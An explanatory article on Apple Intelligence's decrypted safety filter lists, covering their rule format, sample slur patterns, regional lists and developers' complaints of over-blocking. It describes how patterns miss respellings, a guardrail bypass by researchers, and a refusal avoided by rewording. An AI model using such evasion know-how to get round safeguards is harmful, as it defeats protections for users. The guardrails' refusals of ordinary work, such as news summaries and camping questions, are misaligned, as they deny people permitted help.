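# The Decrypted Apple Intelligence Safety Filter Lists of 2025

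## Apple's on-device AI and how its filter files became public

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple ships these features with encrypted override files of filter rules, which list words, phrases and text patterns that a given feature should refuse or treat with special care. In mid-2025 a developer known as BlueFalconHD decrypted the files and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could then read the individual entries in a part of Apple's safety system that the company had described only in outline.

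### Apple Intelligence and the on-device model

The first Apple Intelligence features came out in late October 2024 with iOS 18.1 and macOS 15.1, going by the dated entries in *Posts Tagged "Apple Intelligence"*, an index on Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog. Apple added others later, and by mid-2025 the features could rewrite, proofread, and summarize text, draft replies to emails and messages, and make pictures, including custom emoji, which Apple calls Genmoji.

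Apple Intelligence uses two language models for text. The larger one runs on Apple's servers. The smaller, on-device model runs on the user's phone or computer and has about three billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Apple gives the details in a technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). To make the small model fit, Apple stores most of its parameters at two bits each, which reduces its size to under a gigabyte. This compression slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple recommends the model for tasks such as summarizing text or extracting names and dates, and warns developers against using it as a chatbot for general knowledge.

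For each feature, Apple adds an adapter to the shared model, a small set of extra parameters trained for that job. This division by feature is visible on a Mac's disk. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026), an article from an independent site about the Mac, lists 28 sealed disk images that macOS 26.2 loads at startup when AI is on. Their file names refer to mail replies, message replies, summaries, proofreading, and friendly, professional and concise tones. One name contains the words "safety guardrail", for a model that generates code. A similar image for ordinary language was present in macOS 15.5 and appears to be gone from 26.2. Apple also divides its filter rules by feature, though the article does not cover the override files.

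At first only Apple's own features could use the on-device model. In June 2025, Apple announced the Foundation Models framework, which lets other companies' apps send the model text and get text back. In the announcement, quoted by Tsai (2025), Apple promised developers AI that works offline, protects privacy and costs nothing per request. Apple's *macOS 26 release notes* list the framework as a new feature. Apple built safety checks into the framework that also apply to the apps using it, so what Apple blocks began to matter in practice to people outside the company.

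This section describes the situation in 2025, some of which has since changed. Apple has announced new AI features for Siri, and the developer Simon Willison notes on his weblog that the company is licensing a custom model derived from Google's Gemini (Willison, 2026).

### What Apple said about safety in 2025

Apple explained its safety measures that year in a video session for app developers at its June conference, a web article about the new models, and the technical report, which it released on July 17. The three overlap heavily, and together they describe protection at several points between the training data and the finished feature.

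Apple's safety measures begin with the training data. Apple trains its models on licensed material, public datasets and pages from its own web crawler, and it filters this text to remove profanity, unsafe material and some kinds of personal information. A separate Apple notice on its training datasets also mentions filtering crawled and public data. According to the technical report, Apple's engineers found that blunt hand-written rules for picking good-quality pages were discarding useful text, so they relaxed some of the rules and let trained models do more of the sorting. That change concerned the quality of the data rather than its safety, but any word filter that works by fixed rules has the same weakness.

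After the main training run, Apple trains the shared model further to behave acceptably in every supported language, then mixes safety examples into the training of the adapters. In each region, it also has people try to provoke bad output (red teaming) and consults legal, language and cultural experts inside and outside the company.

Apple decides what counts as sensitive content using a taxonomy that had 6 categories and 58 subcategories in mid-2025. It named only three of the areas covered: slurs, hate speech and hate symbols; controversial and sensitive topics; and algorithmic biases and stereotypes. The company updates the taxonomy as it reassesses risks and as the models gain abilities. Outsiders could tell roughly what the taxonomy covered, but not whether a particular sentence would get through.

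Apple also uses guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can stop or change its input or output. Apple's fullest explanation of them is its developer session *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). In it, an Apple AI safety engineer says that the guardrails check everything an app sends to the model, including the developer's standing instructions, the model's calls to outside tools and the user's request. They also check the model's answer, so a cleverly worded request that gets past the first check can still fail the second. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error instead of an answer, and the developer has to decide what to tell the user.

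The engineer compares the arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Apple's guardrails are the bottom slice. Developers add more slices by handling user input carefully, taking measures specific to the app, and giving the model safety instructions, which the engineer admits are "not bulletproof".

Word lists come up in the session only as a suggestion for app developers. The engineer suggests that a developer who wants to keep a trivia game away from controversial subjects might draw up a list of forbidden keywords. Developers with machine-learning experience could train a classifier, a small model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, which the engineer calls more robust. Apple described its own guardrails as "trained by Apple", so a listener could reasonably have concluded that Apple itself used the more robust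 method and left keyword lists to app makers.

The technical report comes much closer to describing the override files. In the text in circulation by late August 2025, Apple explains that it may add terms related to a newly found risk to an "overrides list" for special handling while it works on that risk for the next version of its models. For example, a slur in a request might lead to a warning in the writing tools or a refusal to make a Genmoji. Apple thus acknowledged a word list and gave a reason for having one. A list is a sensible stopgap because adding a line to a file is much faster than retraining a model. The examples also confirm that the same word can have different consequences in different features. Apple did not reveal the list's length or contents, and a reader of its one-sentence description would probably have assumed the list was short.

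Apple may have added the report's line about an overrides list because the decrypted files had already revealed it. The report came out ten days after the files had drawn wide attention, and the web article, in which Apple (2025) gave nearly the same account of its safety work, has no sentence about such a list. But the article also omits the figures of 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and it is shorter and less technical than the report in most other respects. The line could equally be there because the longer report had room for more detail, and neither document shows which explanation is right.

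### From the June betas to Hacker News

Apple released the first developer betas of macOS 26 and its other new systems in June 2025, the same week it announced Foundation Models. The decrypted copy of the override files is dated June 28. BlueFalconHD posted the files on GitHub in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, which refers readers to separate notes on how the work was done.

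The files reached a wider audience about a week later through Hacker News, a site where programmers post and discuss links. The post was titled "I extracted the safety filters from Apple Intelligence models", and a daily recap, Hacker News Highlights' *Extracted Apple Intelligence safety filters, Loss of individuality in society, Bitchat* (2025), lists it among the site's top ten posts for July 7. Tildes, a smaller forum, had its own thread, *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, which linked to the Hacker News discussion.

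The date alone does not show which version of macOS the files came from. The macOS 26 betas were new that month, but the finished macOS 15 also included Apple Intelligence, and The Eclectic Light Company found the guardrail disk image for ordinary language in version 15.5. The lists are best read as a snapshot, because Apple can change such files when it updates its software. Apple also changed the surrounding components between macOS 15.5 and 26.2, adding ten AI disk images and removing five.

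BlueFalconHD examined software that Apple itself had delivered to customers. Nobody has reported that an Apple employee passed on documents or that an intruder got into Apple's servers, so calling the episode a leak is misleading. The year before, others had found system prompts, the plain-language instructions that a model receives before the user's text, in files from a macOS 15.1 beta (Willison, 2024). The difference in 2025 was that Apple had encrypted the material.

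Because the disclosed files are working parts of a product, they are evidence of the rules Apple shipped, whereas an internal memo might show only what someone had proposed. But the files lack the discussion that would surround a memo. Their entries don't record who added them, when, or what complaint or test result prompted them, so any account of Apple's motives is a guess unless it draws on other sources.

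### Why encryption did not keep the files secret

Encryption keeps a file from people who lack the key. But a phone or computer that checks text against an encrypted word list must be able to decrypt it, often without a network connection. The device must therefore have both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it at some point. Because the owner controls the device, they can recover the contents with enough skill and patience.

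The same applies to other files on Apple's devices. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, by the security firm Securing, describes how Apple protects the AI models that outside developers put in their apps. The app arrives with its model encrypted, and Apple's server sends the key to the device when the user first opens the app. Apple makes the key hard to get at, but the key has to reach the device.

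Apple could have kept the lists private by checking text on its own servers, but the features would then have needed a connection and sent users' words to Apple. That would have removed the two main advantages Apple advertises for the on-device model. Encrypting the lists on the device may still have been worthwhile. It keeps a long list of slurs from appearing in an ordinary file search and makes it slightly harder to look up which spellings the filter misses.

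The seals on the disk images would not have stopped people from reading the contents, because they guard only against tampering. As The Eclectic Light Company explains, macOS checks the seal before it loads an image to make sure that nobody has altered the contents.

Some other models on Apple's devices also appear to be open to inspection. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) is a census of the small models that Apple builds into its systems for single tasks, such as filtering text-message spam or predicting when a battery will finish charging. Researchers at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana gathered 1,137 models and related files from six system images and two devices, one of them virtual. In 368 of these, just under a third, their software found readable learned parameters and no encryption that it could recognize.

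That figure could be too low or too high. The software sampled only a small stretch of each file, so the authors call 368 a lower bound. But 43 of the 281 files they identified as raw numbers passed the test on samples in which every value was the same, and a stricter test would exclude them, leaving 238. The census did not cover the override files, so it cannot show whether Apple has since protected those better.

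Apple encrypted its word lists but left many of its models unencrypted. The lists were still more revealing once exposed, because anyone can understand a list of words, while a model's parameters take special tools to interpret. Agyemang and colleagues also found the settings for Apple's US English spam filter. These included the score at which a message counts as promotional, 0.85, and fields for regular expressions, which are text patterns that can each match many spellings of a word. Apple had left those fields empty and relied on the model alone, whereas it wrote out explicit rules for Apple Intelligence.

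The same authors sent three reports to Apple's security team. One described a crash that occurs when an app loads a particular Apple model. The other two described internal details that Apple had left readable in its files, namely identifiers from its build system and the path of a storage location. Apple reproduced the crash, replied that "it does not cross a security boundary", and declined all three reports. The authors agree with that judgment. They had not reported the readable parameters, so Apple did not rule on those directly. But its answer on the identifiers and the storage path suggests that it does not consider reading internal information from one's own device a security breach. By that standard, BlueFalconHD's work would probably not count as one either, even though Apple had encrypted the files.

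## What the published filter files contain

BlueFalconHD published the override files in nested folders. In the Tildes thread *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a reader, tibpoe, complained that the nesting made the collection very hard to understand. The file format is simple, though, and the output filter for Apple's coding assistant shows most of it.

### The coding assistant's filter

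The filter's full name is `com.apple.gm.safety_deny.output.code_intelligence.base`. Apple has not published a key to these names, so the meaning of each part is an educated guess.

The first part, "com.apple", is the company's web address backwards, which programmers commonly use to keep different companies' software names from clashing. "Gm" probably stands for "generative model". "Safety_deny" seems to mean a list of things to refuse. Apple also uses the word "deny" in its guidance for app developers, recommending in one heading that they add a deny list of blocked terms, according to dive's outline of the guidance in *llm.codes vs Apple Documentation*. "Output" means the rules apply to what the model writes, and "code_intelligence" is the feature.

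"Base" is harder to interpret. It could mark a general list that applies in every language and region, but Apple also uses the word in the names of its models. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how Apple's devices talk to its AI servers and sent requests to a model whose name ends in ".base". In that name, "base" probably means the general model without an adapter, and it could mean the same in the filter's name.

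Apple sorts the rules in the file by what happens when one matches. A reject rule blocks the whole answer. A remove rule deletes the matching words and lets the rest through, and a replace rule swaps them for words given in the file. Each action has one set of rules for exact phrases and another for regular expressions, which makes six types.

Suppose the assistant writes the comment "returns the height of the dyke in metres", and a rule matches "dyke". A reject rule would block the whole answer. A remove rule would leave "returns the height of the in metres". A replace rule might produce "returns the height of the sea wall in metres", if Apple had written the rule with that meaning in mind.

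Deleting a word from a comment does no harm, but deleting or altering a name in the code itself can break the program or change what it does without warning. Rejecting the answer is clumsier, but the programmer knows that something went wrong, which may be why Apple put the slurs in this file under reject.

The rule type does not determine what the user sees. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* mentions a warning as one outcome, but none of the six rule types is a warning. Presumably the filter reports a match and each feature handles it separately, so the same reject rule could produce a warning in one feature and an error in another.

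### How a rule behaves

One of the file's patterns is `(?i)\bhebe\b`. "Hebe" is a derogatory word for a Jewish person. The `(?i)` makes the pattern ignore capitalization. Each `\b` marks a word boundary, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets something else, such as a space, a comma or the end of the text, so the pattern matches "hebe" only as a whole word.

The pattern also matches mentions of Hebe, the Greek goddess of youth, and hebe, a garden shrub from New Zealand.

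The file has a similar pattern for "dyke", a slur for a lesbian that some lesbians also use for themselves. The table shows what the two patterns should do with a range of ordinary text, based on the usual rules for regular expressions, not on device tests.

| Text | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hebe, goddess of youth | Yes | Whole word; capitals make no difference |
| a hedge of hebe | Yes | Whole word |
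| Hebei (a Chinese province) | No | Another letter follows |
| hebes | No | The plural "s" is another letter |
| Dick Van Dyke | Yes | The surname's last part is a whole word |
| Anthony van Dyck | No | Different spelling |
| the dyke burst in the storm | Yes | Whole word |
| Dyke March (a lesbian pride event) | Yes | Whole word |
| `dyke_height` | No | An underscore counts as part of a word |
| `dykeHeight` | No | Another letter follows |
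| `dyke-height` | Yes | A hyphen ends the word |

The word boundaries prevent some false positives. A plain search for the four letters would also block every mention of Hebei, a Chinese province with more than 70 million people. But the boundaries also let through any spelling that swaps a letter for a digit, and the plural of either slur unless another rule covers it. Apple could catch these with looser patterns, but those would produce more false positives.

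In code, the results depend on how programmers name things, even when they mean no offence. A programmer working on flood defences could lose the whole answer by naming a variable `dyke`, though `dyke_height` should cause no trouble.

Some of these results could change depending on how Apple's filter decides where a word ends. The regular expressions built into Swift, Apple's programming language, follow a newer standard by default, in which an apostrophe or a full stop between two letters does not end a word. Under that standard, "Hebe's" and `dyke.height` would get through, but the older rule would block both. The patterns alone don't show which rule Apple's filter follows.

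The second is timing. Language models produce text piece by piece, and the Foundation Models framework can pass an unfinished answer to an app as it grows. If a filter checked the answer after the model had written "dyke" but before it added "_height", it would match "dyke" as a whole word and block the answer, which would not happen if it checked only the finished text.

Whether a term should be blocked often depends on the rest of the sentence, so more careful patterns would not solve the underlying problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for training data and of guardrail models, covers a blocklist that removes any text containing a listed sexual term. The audit cites earlier research which found that such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, as well as harmless mentions of body parts and identities. Blocking "Dyke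 March" is the same kind of mistake. Apple's rule would block the event's name in an answer from the coding assistant, such as code for a calendar of pride events.

### The elephant phrase

The exact phrases to reject include "xylophone copious opportunity defined elephant", which makes no sense as a sentence.

It is most likely a test string. Engineers can check that the filter works by asking the coding assistant to print the five words, which nobody would write by accident, and seeing whether the block appears. This avoids typing slurs into test software or leaving them in its records. Antivirus products have long treated the EICAR file, a harmless piece of text, as a virus for a similar reason, so that customers can test them.

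The phrase is matched exactly, so it would test only whether the file had loaded and exact matching worked. A fault in the handling of regular expressions could go unnoticed. The test also depends on the model repeating the phrase correctly, because this filter checks the model's output.

The odd phrase could also be a marker for recognizing copies of the list, like the invented streets that mapmakers have sometimes added to their maps. That seems less likely for a file that Apple encrypted and didn't expect anyone to copy. Apple has not publicly explained the phrase, so its use as a test remains unconfirmed.

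### Lists for other features

The collection also covers mail replies, summaries and image generation. Apple keeps separate rules for a model's input and its output, and which of the two is better to check depends on the feature.

A good summary may need to repeat an offensive word. If a newspaper article reports that a politician used a slur, a reject rule on the output would block a summary that accurately quotes it. An input rule would be stricter, because it could block the article even when the summary would have left the slur out.

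Mail replies are different because the model suggests words for the user to send. According to tibpoe, the American list for suggested email replies includes "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant". The first two are ordinary names for groups of people, and the third is a disputed term that many newspapers and politicians use. Apple therefore seems to be steering suggested replies away from whole subjects, as well as from abuse. This is easier to defend in email replies than in a writing tool, because a user who gets no suggestion can still type a reply, while an unwanted remark about race in a suggested reply to a colleague would embarrass the user and Apple.

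Another Tildes reader, PendingKetchup, thought the files were, or at least included, filters for what the image generator would refuse to draw, with many slurs and insults among them. Word lists can't be applied to a finished picture, so such filters have to check the text of the request. They can block a request that contains a slur, but not one that describes the same stereotype in ordinary words.

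For that, Apple needs a check that considers the whole request, and it appears to have worked on one. In *6th August 2024*, Willison (2024) quoted a system prompt from a beta that instructs a model to label each image request safe or unsafe and name any categories it violates. The twelve categories include gore, nudity, self-harm, weapons and terrorism. Only one, "offensive words", is the kind of problem that a blocklist handles best. The prompt shows Apple's approach in a test version, but not whether the finished product used it.

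A filter list stored on a Mac may belong to a feature that runs on Apple's servers. Dittmar and colleagues tested where macOS 15.4 sent each kind of request. Image generation, Genmoji, proofreading, rewriting and the automatic summaries in the Mail inbox stayed on the device. Suggested mail replies and summaries that the user asked for went to Apple's servers. The system chooses where to process each request without notifying the user.

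The mail-reply list may therefore have applied to text that a larger model wrote on a server, perhaps with the device checking the suggestion. It could also have been meant for an on-device version of the feature. The Eclectic Light Company later found a component for mail replies among the disk images that macOS 26.2 loads, which fits the second explanation. In either case, Apple could have further checks on its servers that a search of a customer's Mac would not find.

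### Languages and regions

Apple also divides the lists by language and region, which makes sense because a word can be abusive in one country and harmless in another, and people express local prejudices in local terms.

Tibpoe compared the Danish mail-reply list with the American one and found the same terms, translated into Danish. Tibpoe argued that a list written with Denmark in mind would have included words for migrants and Roma people, and took their absence as a clue to Apple's motives. The entry "Black Americans" makes sense for a company worried about American arguments over race, but it is an odd priority for emails in Danish.

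This is one reader's observation about one pair of lists, and tibpoe quoted only a few entries. Danish slurs could be in another file. BlueFalconHD's copy also dates from June 2025, when Apple was still preparing Danish support, so the list might have been a first draft that local staff had yet to revise.

The finding fits Apple's account of how it adds languages. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* says the company extended its safety tests to new languages partly by machine translation, which native speakers then refined, and that it also looked at precedents from earlier product decisions. That account concerns test questions, not blocklists, but Apple might well have started its word lists from translations too. If so, the Danish list shows clearer signs of the machine translation than of the native speakers' refinement.

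Apple's filtering had been inconsistent across regions before, even for plain slurs. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) records an anti-Asian slur that Apple refused to engrave on products in Canada and Taiwan but not in Japan. The Danish list has nearly the opposite problem, since Apple seems to have copied in another country's concerns, which fit Denmark poorly.

### What the lists cannot show

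Some rules in the files may not be in use. Apple could ship a list for an unreleased feature, or leave an old one in place after the software has stopped reading it. The lists also don't show what happens when two rules match the same text. If the filter removes words before it looks for phrases to reject, a remove rule could let through an answer that the filter would otherwise have rejected.

App developers can also change some of the checks. Apple offers a more permissive guardrail setting for apps that transform existing text. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer using this setting reported that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5 and macOS 26.5. The developer did not know why. The cause could have been a new word list, a retrained guardrail model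 or a fault, and a copy of the lists from June 2025 does not help determine which.

The files also don't record how often a rule fires. The pattern for "hebe" might block something every day or might never have matched outside Apple's own tests. The number of entries is a poor guide to the filters' effect, because Apple can repeat one term in the lists for several features and languages, and a single regular expression can cover dozens of spellings. One badly chosen common word could block thousands of harmless requests and affect users more than a long list of rarely matched terms.

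The largest gap in the published files is that they omit whatever else checks the text. Apple's guardrail models, for which it added training data in each new language, can block a sentence that contains no listed word. In the third beta of Apple's 2025 systems, one developer found that the on-device model would not answer "What is the capital of France?" The same question failed for several other real countries but worked for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the developer suspected that the names of real countries were the trigger. A blocklist of country names would explain the pattern, but so would a guardrail model that had become too sensitive to politics. BlueFalconHD's copy of the files is older than that beta, so it cannot rule out either explanation.

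Research on other companies' filters suggests that a word list may leave much of the filtering to the models used alongside it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compares the blocklist of sexual terms with three guardrail models. The agreement scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other filters in the audit, including one based on a database of hate speech, agreed only weakly with every guardrail model.

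The audit also examined sentences that none of the filters had flagged but that a guardrail model judged unsafe. For one such model, Qwen3Guard, 24.0% of these verdicts concerned non-violent crime and 22.8% concerned politically sensitive topics, neither of which the filters covered. The audit did not test Apple's lists and models, which are different, so these figures can't be applied to them. But they are a good reason not to treat a word's absence from the published files as proof that Apple allows the subject.

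The technical report's description of the filter entries as a stopgap for new risks may be true of some, but it doesn't fit the slurs in the coding assistant's filter well, because they are decades old. Apple may have noticed only recently that its model could produce them, or it may want a permanent minimum safeguard that doesn't depend on how well the model behaves. The second seems more likely for words this familiar, since even a much better model could occasionally write one.

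## How readers and app developers responded

The decrypted files drew a burst of attention from programmers in July 2025 but little from anyone else. Meanwhile, app developers who had never mentioned the lists were complaining to Apple that its guardrails blocked harmless text.

### Press coverage

Coverage consisted mostly of links. Tech / Daily (2025), a newsletter, listed BlueFalconHD's post among ten links on July 7 without comment. The aggregator FeedBagel summarized BlueFalconHD's page in one sentence and quoted it twice. SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, an entry in a directory of software projects, is longer but mainly restates the project's own description.

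The closest thing to a news article seems to have been a piece on the site Success Quarterly. Oxalis, another reader on Tildes, recommended it as a good summary. Tibpoe disagreed and said it sounded like "an AI-expanded version of the README", the notes BlueFalconHD had posted with the files.

No major technology outlet appears to have covered the lists. The system prompts found in a macOS beta the year before received more coverage. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) quoted them at length, including an instruction to the model not to hallucinate, and Willison wrote about them too. The prompts were probably easier to write about because they were short, in plain English and sometimes funny. The lists were spread across a confusing set of folders and full of slurs that most publications would hesitate to print.

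Interest also faded quickly. About two months after BlueFalconHD created the project, SourcePulse counted 296 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Only ten were from the previous 30 days. With so little reporting, most of what people have said about the contents comes from a few readers who opened some of the files and picked out what struck them.

### Apple's silence on the files

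Apple does not appear to have commented on the disclosure. It did answer Reuters in November 2026 about a different undisclosed list, which keeps certain phrases out of the iPhone keyboard's suggestions, according to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026). Perhaps no news organization as large as Reuters asked about the override files in 2025.

There is no sign that Apple asked GitHub to remove the files, which were still online when SourcePulse recorded its figures. Apple could have argued for removal, since SourcePulse notes that the project has no stated license and contains Apple's proprietary material, which could make redistribution legally risky. In 2018, Apple used a copyright notice to get leaked iPhone startup code taken off GitHub. But a notice about the word lists would have confirmed that they were genuine and probably brought them the press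 coverage they had missed.

It is unknown whether Apple changed the lists after they became public. BlueFalconHD changed the project about three weeks before SourcePulse's count, but the decrypted files in the directory were still dated June 28. Readers would need a later copy to see what, if anything, Apple had added or removed.

### A mistaken first reading

Oxalis opened the discussion in *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* by asking whether the files gave access to the system Apple uses to find and report illegal content on people's devices. They do not, as the rules apply only to text going into or coming out of Apple's generative models. They do not search a user's stored photos or documents, or send reports to Apple or the police.

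The mistake is understandable. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. It dropped the plan the next year after privacy advocates objected strongly. Oxalis may have remembered that dispute, and a headline about Apple's "safety filters" could easily suggest photo scanning.

After PendingKetchup's reply about the image generator, Oxalis edited the original comment to say the files were for "the assistant/Siri". This was more accurate, although people use many of the filtered features without speaking to Siri.

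### Whom the lists protect

The Tildes thread had only four comments, from three people. Two of them, tibpoe and PendingKetchup, suspected that Apple was protecting itself. PendingKetchup imagined the headline Apple wanted to prevent, about an AI that willingly draws slurs and insults. Tibpoe pointed to the translated American entries in the Danish list and concluded that Apple's only goal was to stay out of the American media.

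Blocking a slur can serve both Apple and its users. A rule that keeps an insult out of a suggested email protects the recipient as well as Apple's reputation, even if Apple adopted it for selfish reasons.

The two aims would lead to different lists where failing to block a word would hurt someone but make no news, as with a slur for a small group in a language that few foreign reporters read. PendingKetchup suggested looking for slurs that Apple had left out, which would be a good test of the suspicion. If the lists covered the words that American journalists know but missed equally vicious ones elsewhere, tibpoe would have a strong case.

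The Danish list alone is weaker evidence. A company that cared only about American reporters would have had little reason to filter Danish emails, and the translation may have been just a shortcut.

Fear of bad press gives a company a reason to block too much. Reporters can easily write a story about a slur in a generated picture, while an app's failure to summarize an article usually annoys one person briefly. If Apple weighed only the publicity, it would accept many false positives to prevent one offensive result, and users and app developers would have to deal with the wrongly blocked requests.

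### Fixed rules as a safeguard

PendingKetchup also asked why the list was necessary. Apple had trained a model that to some extent associated the listed insults with images, and then stopped people from using those insults in their requests. The model might still show its biases in response to other requests.

A blocklist can't fix that, and Apple never presented one as its only safeguard. A list is quick to update and takes very little computing power to apply, which matters on a phone. It is also predictable, since the same rule applied to the same text always gives the same result.

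Some app developers want predictable safety checks in their own apps. *Pre-inference AI Safety Governor for FoundationModels (Swift, On-Device)* presents Newton Engine, a tool that checks requests before they reach a language model. Its developer objects that safety training is probabilistic and leaves nothing to audit, and wants results that an app maker can record and explain. Newton classifies each request and gives a confidence score as well as matching words, but the argument for consistent checks also applies to blocklists.

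Apple's filter rules were hard for outside developers to predict because Apple encrypted them and its framework didn't report which check had failed. A refusal could look arbitrary to a developer even when it followed a fixed rule.

Replacing the lists with a better filter would not remove every difficulty either. Mobrief's *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) summarizes a paper from Apple's machine-learning group on the computational limits of using filters to keep language models safe.

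### Evasion and outside checking

Oxalis saw two uses for the files. People could run harmless material through the filters to collect false positives, or bad actors could train software to alter illegal material until it passed. The second concern was based on the mistaken belief that Apple was scanning devices, but the real lists carry a milder version of the risk, because anyone who can read a pattern can work out a spelling that it misses.

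The decrypted lists give little advantage to someone trying to evade the filters, though. Anyone with a suitable Apple device could already try different spellings until one worked, which may take only a few minutes because a single gap is enough. A user determined to put a slur in an email can also type it by hand.

Checking the lists for fairness is much harder without the files. A reviewer would have to try thousands of words in every feature and language, and still couldn't be sure whether a word list or some other check had caused each refusal. tibpoe used the files to compare two countries' lists directly and found a problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed outside Apple. PendingKetchup saw another use for the rules, copying them into other companies' systems to make those harder to use for racism and sexism too. Publication probably helped reviewers more than people trying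 to evade the filters, though few people seem to have reviewed the lists.

Apple's guardrails have had more serious weaknesses than a missed spelling. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past the guardrails and told Apple in October 2025. It also reports that Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

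### False positives in other companies' apps

Developers testing the Foundation Models framework in the summer of 2025 found its guardrails too restrictive. One developer, who started the Apple forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, was building a news reader and wanted the on-device model to summarize articles. The framework rejected many of them with a vague message about guardrails. Political stories often failed, even those from mainstream outlets such as Politico, and the developer later added that the framework refused any article about someone dying.

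Other developers had trouble with milder subjects. One wrote that nobody could release an app with a feature that "fails 50% of the time" over supposed safety violations. Another, who was building a camping assistant for places with no phone signal, reported errors on more than half of requests, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent. These figures are rough impressions from frustrated people, and developers whose apps worked had less reason to post.

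Several developers thought the third beta made the filtering worse. One developer could no longer get a title for a passage from a book or a summary of a long quotation. Apple released that beta on July 7, the same day BlueFalconHD's post was among the most popular on Hacker News. The post can't have caused the stricter behavior, because Apple would have finished the software beforehand.

A developer testing an app on their own journal found that the guardrails blocked an entry about a violent crime against a friend. The developer called this well-meant censorship and argued that people have to talk about unsafe things to stay safe. They were considering using a second, downloaded model for text that Apple's would not process. Others asked Apple to let each app choose how strict the guardrails should be.

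### Apple's replies and later changes

Ziqiao Chen, of Apple's developer relations team, answered the first complaint by saying that the framework team was investigating. In a longer reply later in the thread, Apple apologized, promised fewer false positives and asked developers to send in the requests that had wrongly failed. It also asked for their language and region settings, because the guardrails vary with both.

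Apple recommended its permissive setting for news summaries and similar work, and the reply described this setting as a way to turn the guardrails off. Apple warned that it was suitable only for some apps and that the model might still refuse to answer. The advice solved the news reader app's immediate problem, but its developer still had to choose between guardrails that rejected ordinary journalism and almost no guardrails.

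The developer whose question about the capital of France had failed in the third beta found that the model answered it in the fourth, along with questions about other real countries. One person's few test questions show that Apple had fixed a particular fault, but not how far it had loosened the guardrails overall.

Complaints continued in later versions, including iOS 26.5. On iOS 27, a developer using Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests on its servers, often got guardrail errors when analyzing harmless songs. The same request could fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

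The complaint with the most serious consequences came from the makers of one sec, an app that helps people spend less time on social media, in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*. After iOS 26 came out, they added a feature in which users talk through why they want to open a social media app. Many of one sec's users have ADHD or struggle with their mental health, so the app also uses the language model to check whether the person seems to be in deep distress. If so, it shows a banner with sources of help.

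The guardrails often stopped the conversation before the model could answer that question. Without an answer, the app had no signal to show the banner, so the user did not see it even though Apple had not blocked it. People describing a crisis are probably among the most likely to set off a safety filter.

The guardrail may have correctly recognized talk of self-harm, but the error it gave the app didn't specify the reason for the block, which the app needed to know. One sec could show the banner after every guardrail error, but that would also offer crisis support to someone who had only mentioned politics. Its makers asked for more specific errors, and Apple replied that the framework team was investigating.

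The permissive setting would probably not have been a good solution either, because the person talking to one sec might have been vulnerable, which was a good reason to keep some protection.

### What caused the refusals

None of these reports proves that a word list was responsible. Apple's framework can refuse a request because it contains a listed word, because a guardrail model flagged it, or because of the main model's training, and developers often had too little information to tell which. Nobody in the main forum thread mentioned the decrypted files. A developer could have searched them for words from a rejected article, but a match would not have shown that the framework was using that list.

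Some of the details fit a trained model better than a blocklist. "Water" and "tent" would be strange entries in a blocklist, but a badly tuned guardrail model might flag advice about outdoor survival as dangerous. The developer of an email app called DoomMail got around a refusal by asking the model to summarize "the text" instead of "the content". Banning the word "content" would make no sense, so a trained model was probably reacting to the phrasing.

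The song errors on iOS 27 are harder to interpret. A fixed rule applied to the request would have given the same result every time, but the guardrails also check the model's answer. The wording of that answer can change between attempts, so a listed word could have appeared in one answer and not in the next. The cause of the refusals for articles about deaths is equally unclear, since either a rule matching "killed" or the model's tendency to refuse violent content could have blocked them.

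## Other outside views of Apple's content rules

App developers in 2025 were trying to work out hidden rules from refusals, which is slow but possible. Researchers had done this four years earlier with a different Apple filter that is unrelated to AI.

### Words Apple would not engrave

Apple engraves short messages on iPads, AirTags and some other products, but it refuses certain words, and in 2021 it had published no rules about which ones. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) reconstructs many of the rules by trial and error. The University of Toronto researchers had collected 505,902 words and phrases censored by other products, many of them Chinese chat apps and games. In May and June 2021 they submitted each one to the service that checks engravings in Apple's online stores for mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States.

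When the store rejected an entry, their software removed characters from each end, one at a time, until it found the part that caused the rejection. It then added unrelated letters on either side of that part to test whether Apple also blocked it inside longer words.

This produced 1,105 rules. The engraving filter is harder to evade than the two patterns from the coding assistant's file because it matches many digits and symbols that people substitute for letters. Where Apple blocks "poo", it also blocks "p00" and "p-o_o". This matching also causes some odd false positives. One Twitter user complained that Apple would not engrave "banner". The filter ignores missing E's and doubled N's, so it treats "banner" as a spelling of "beaner", a slur for Mexicans.

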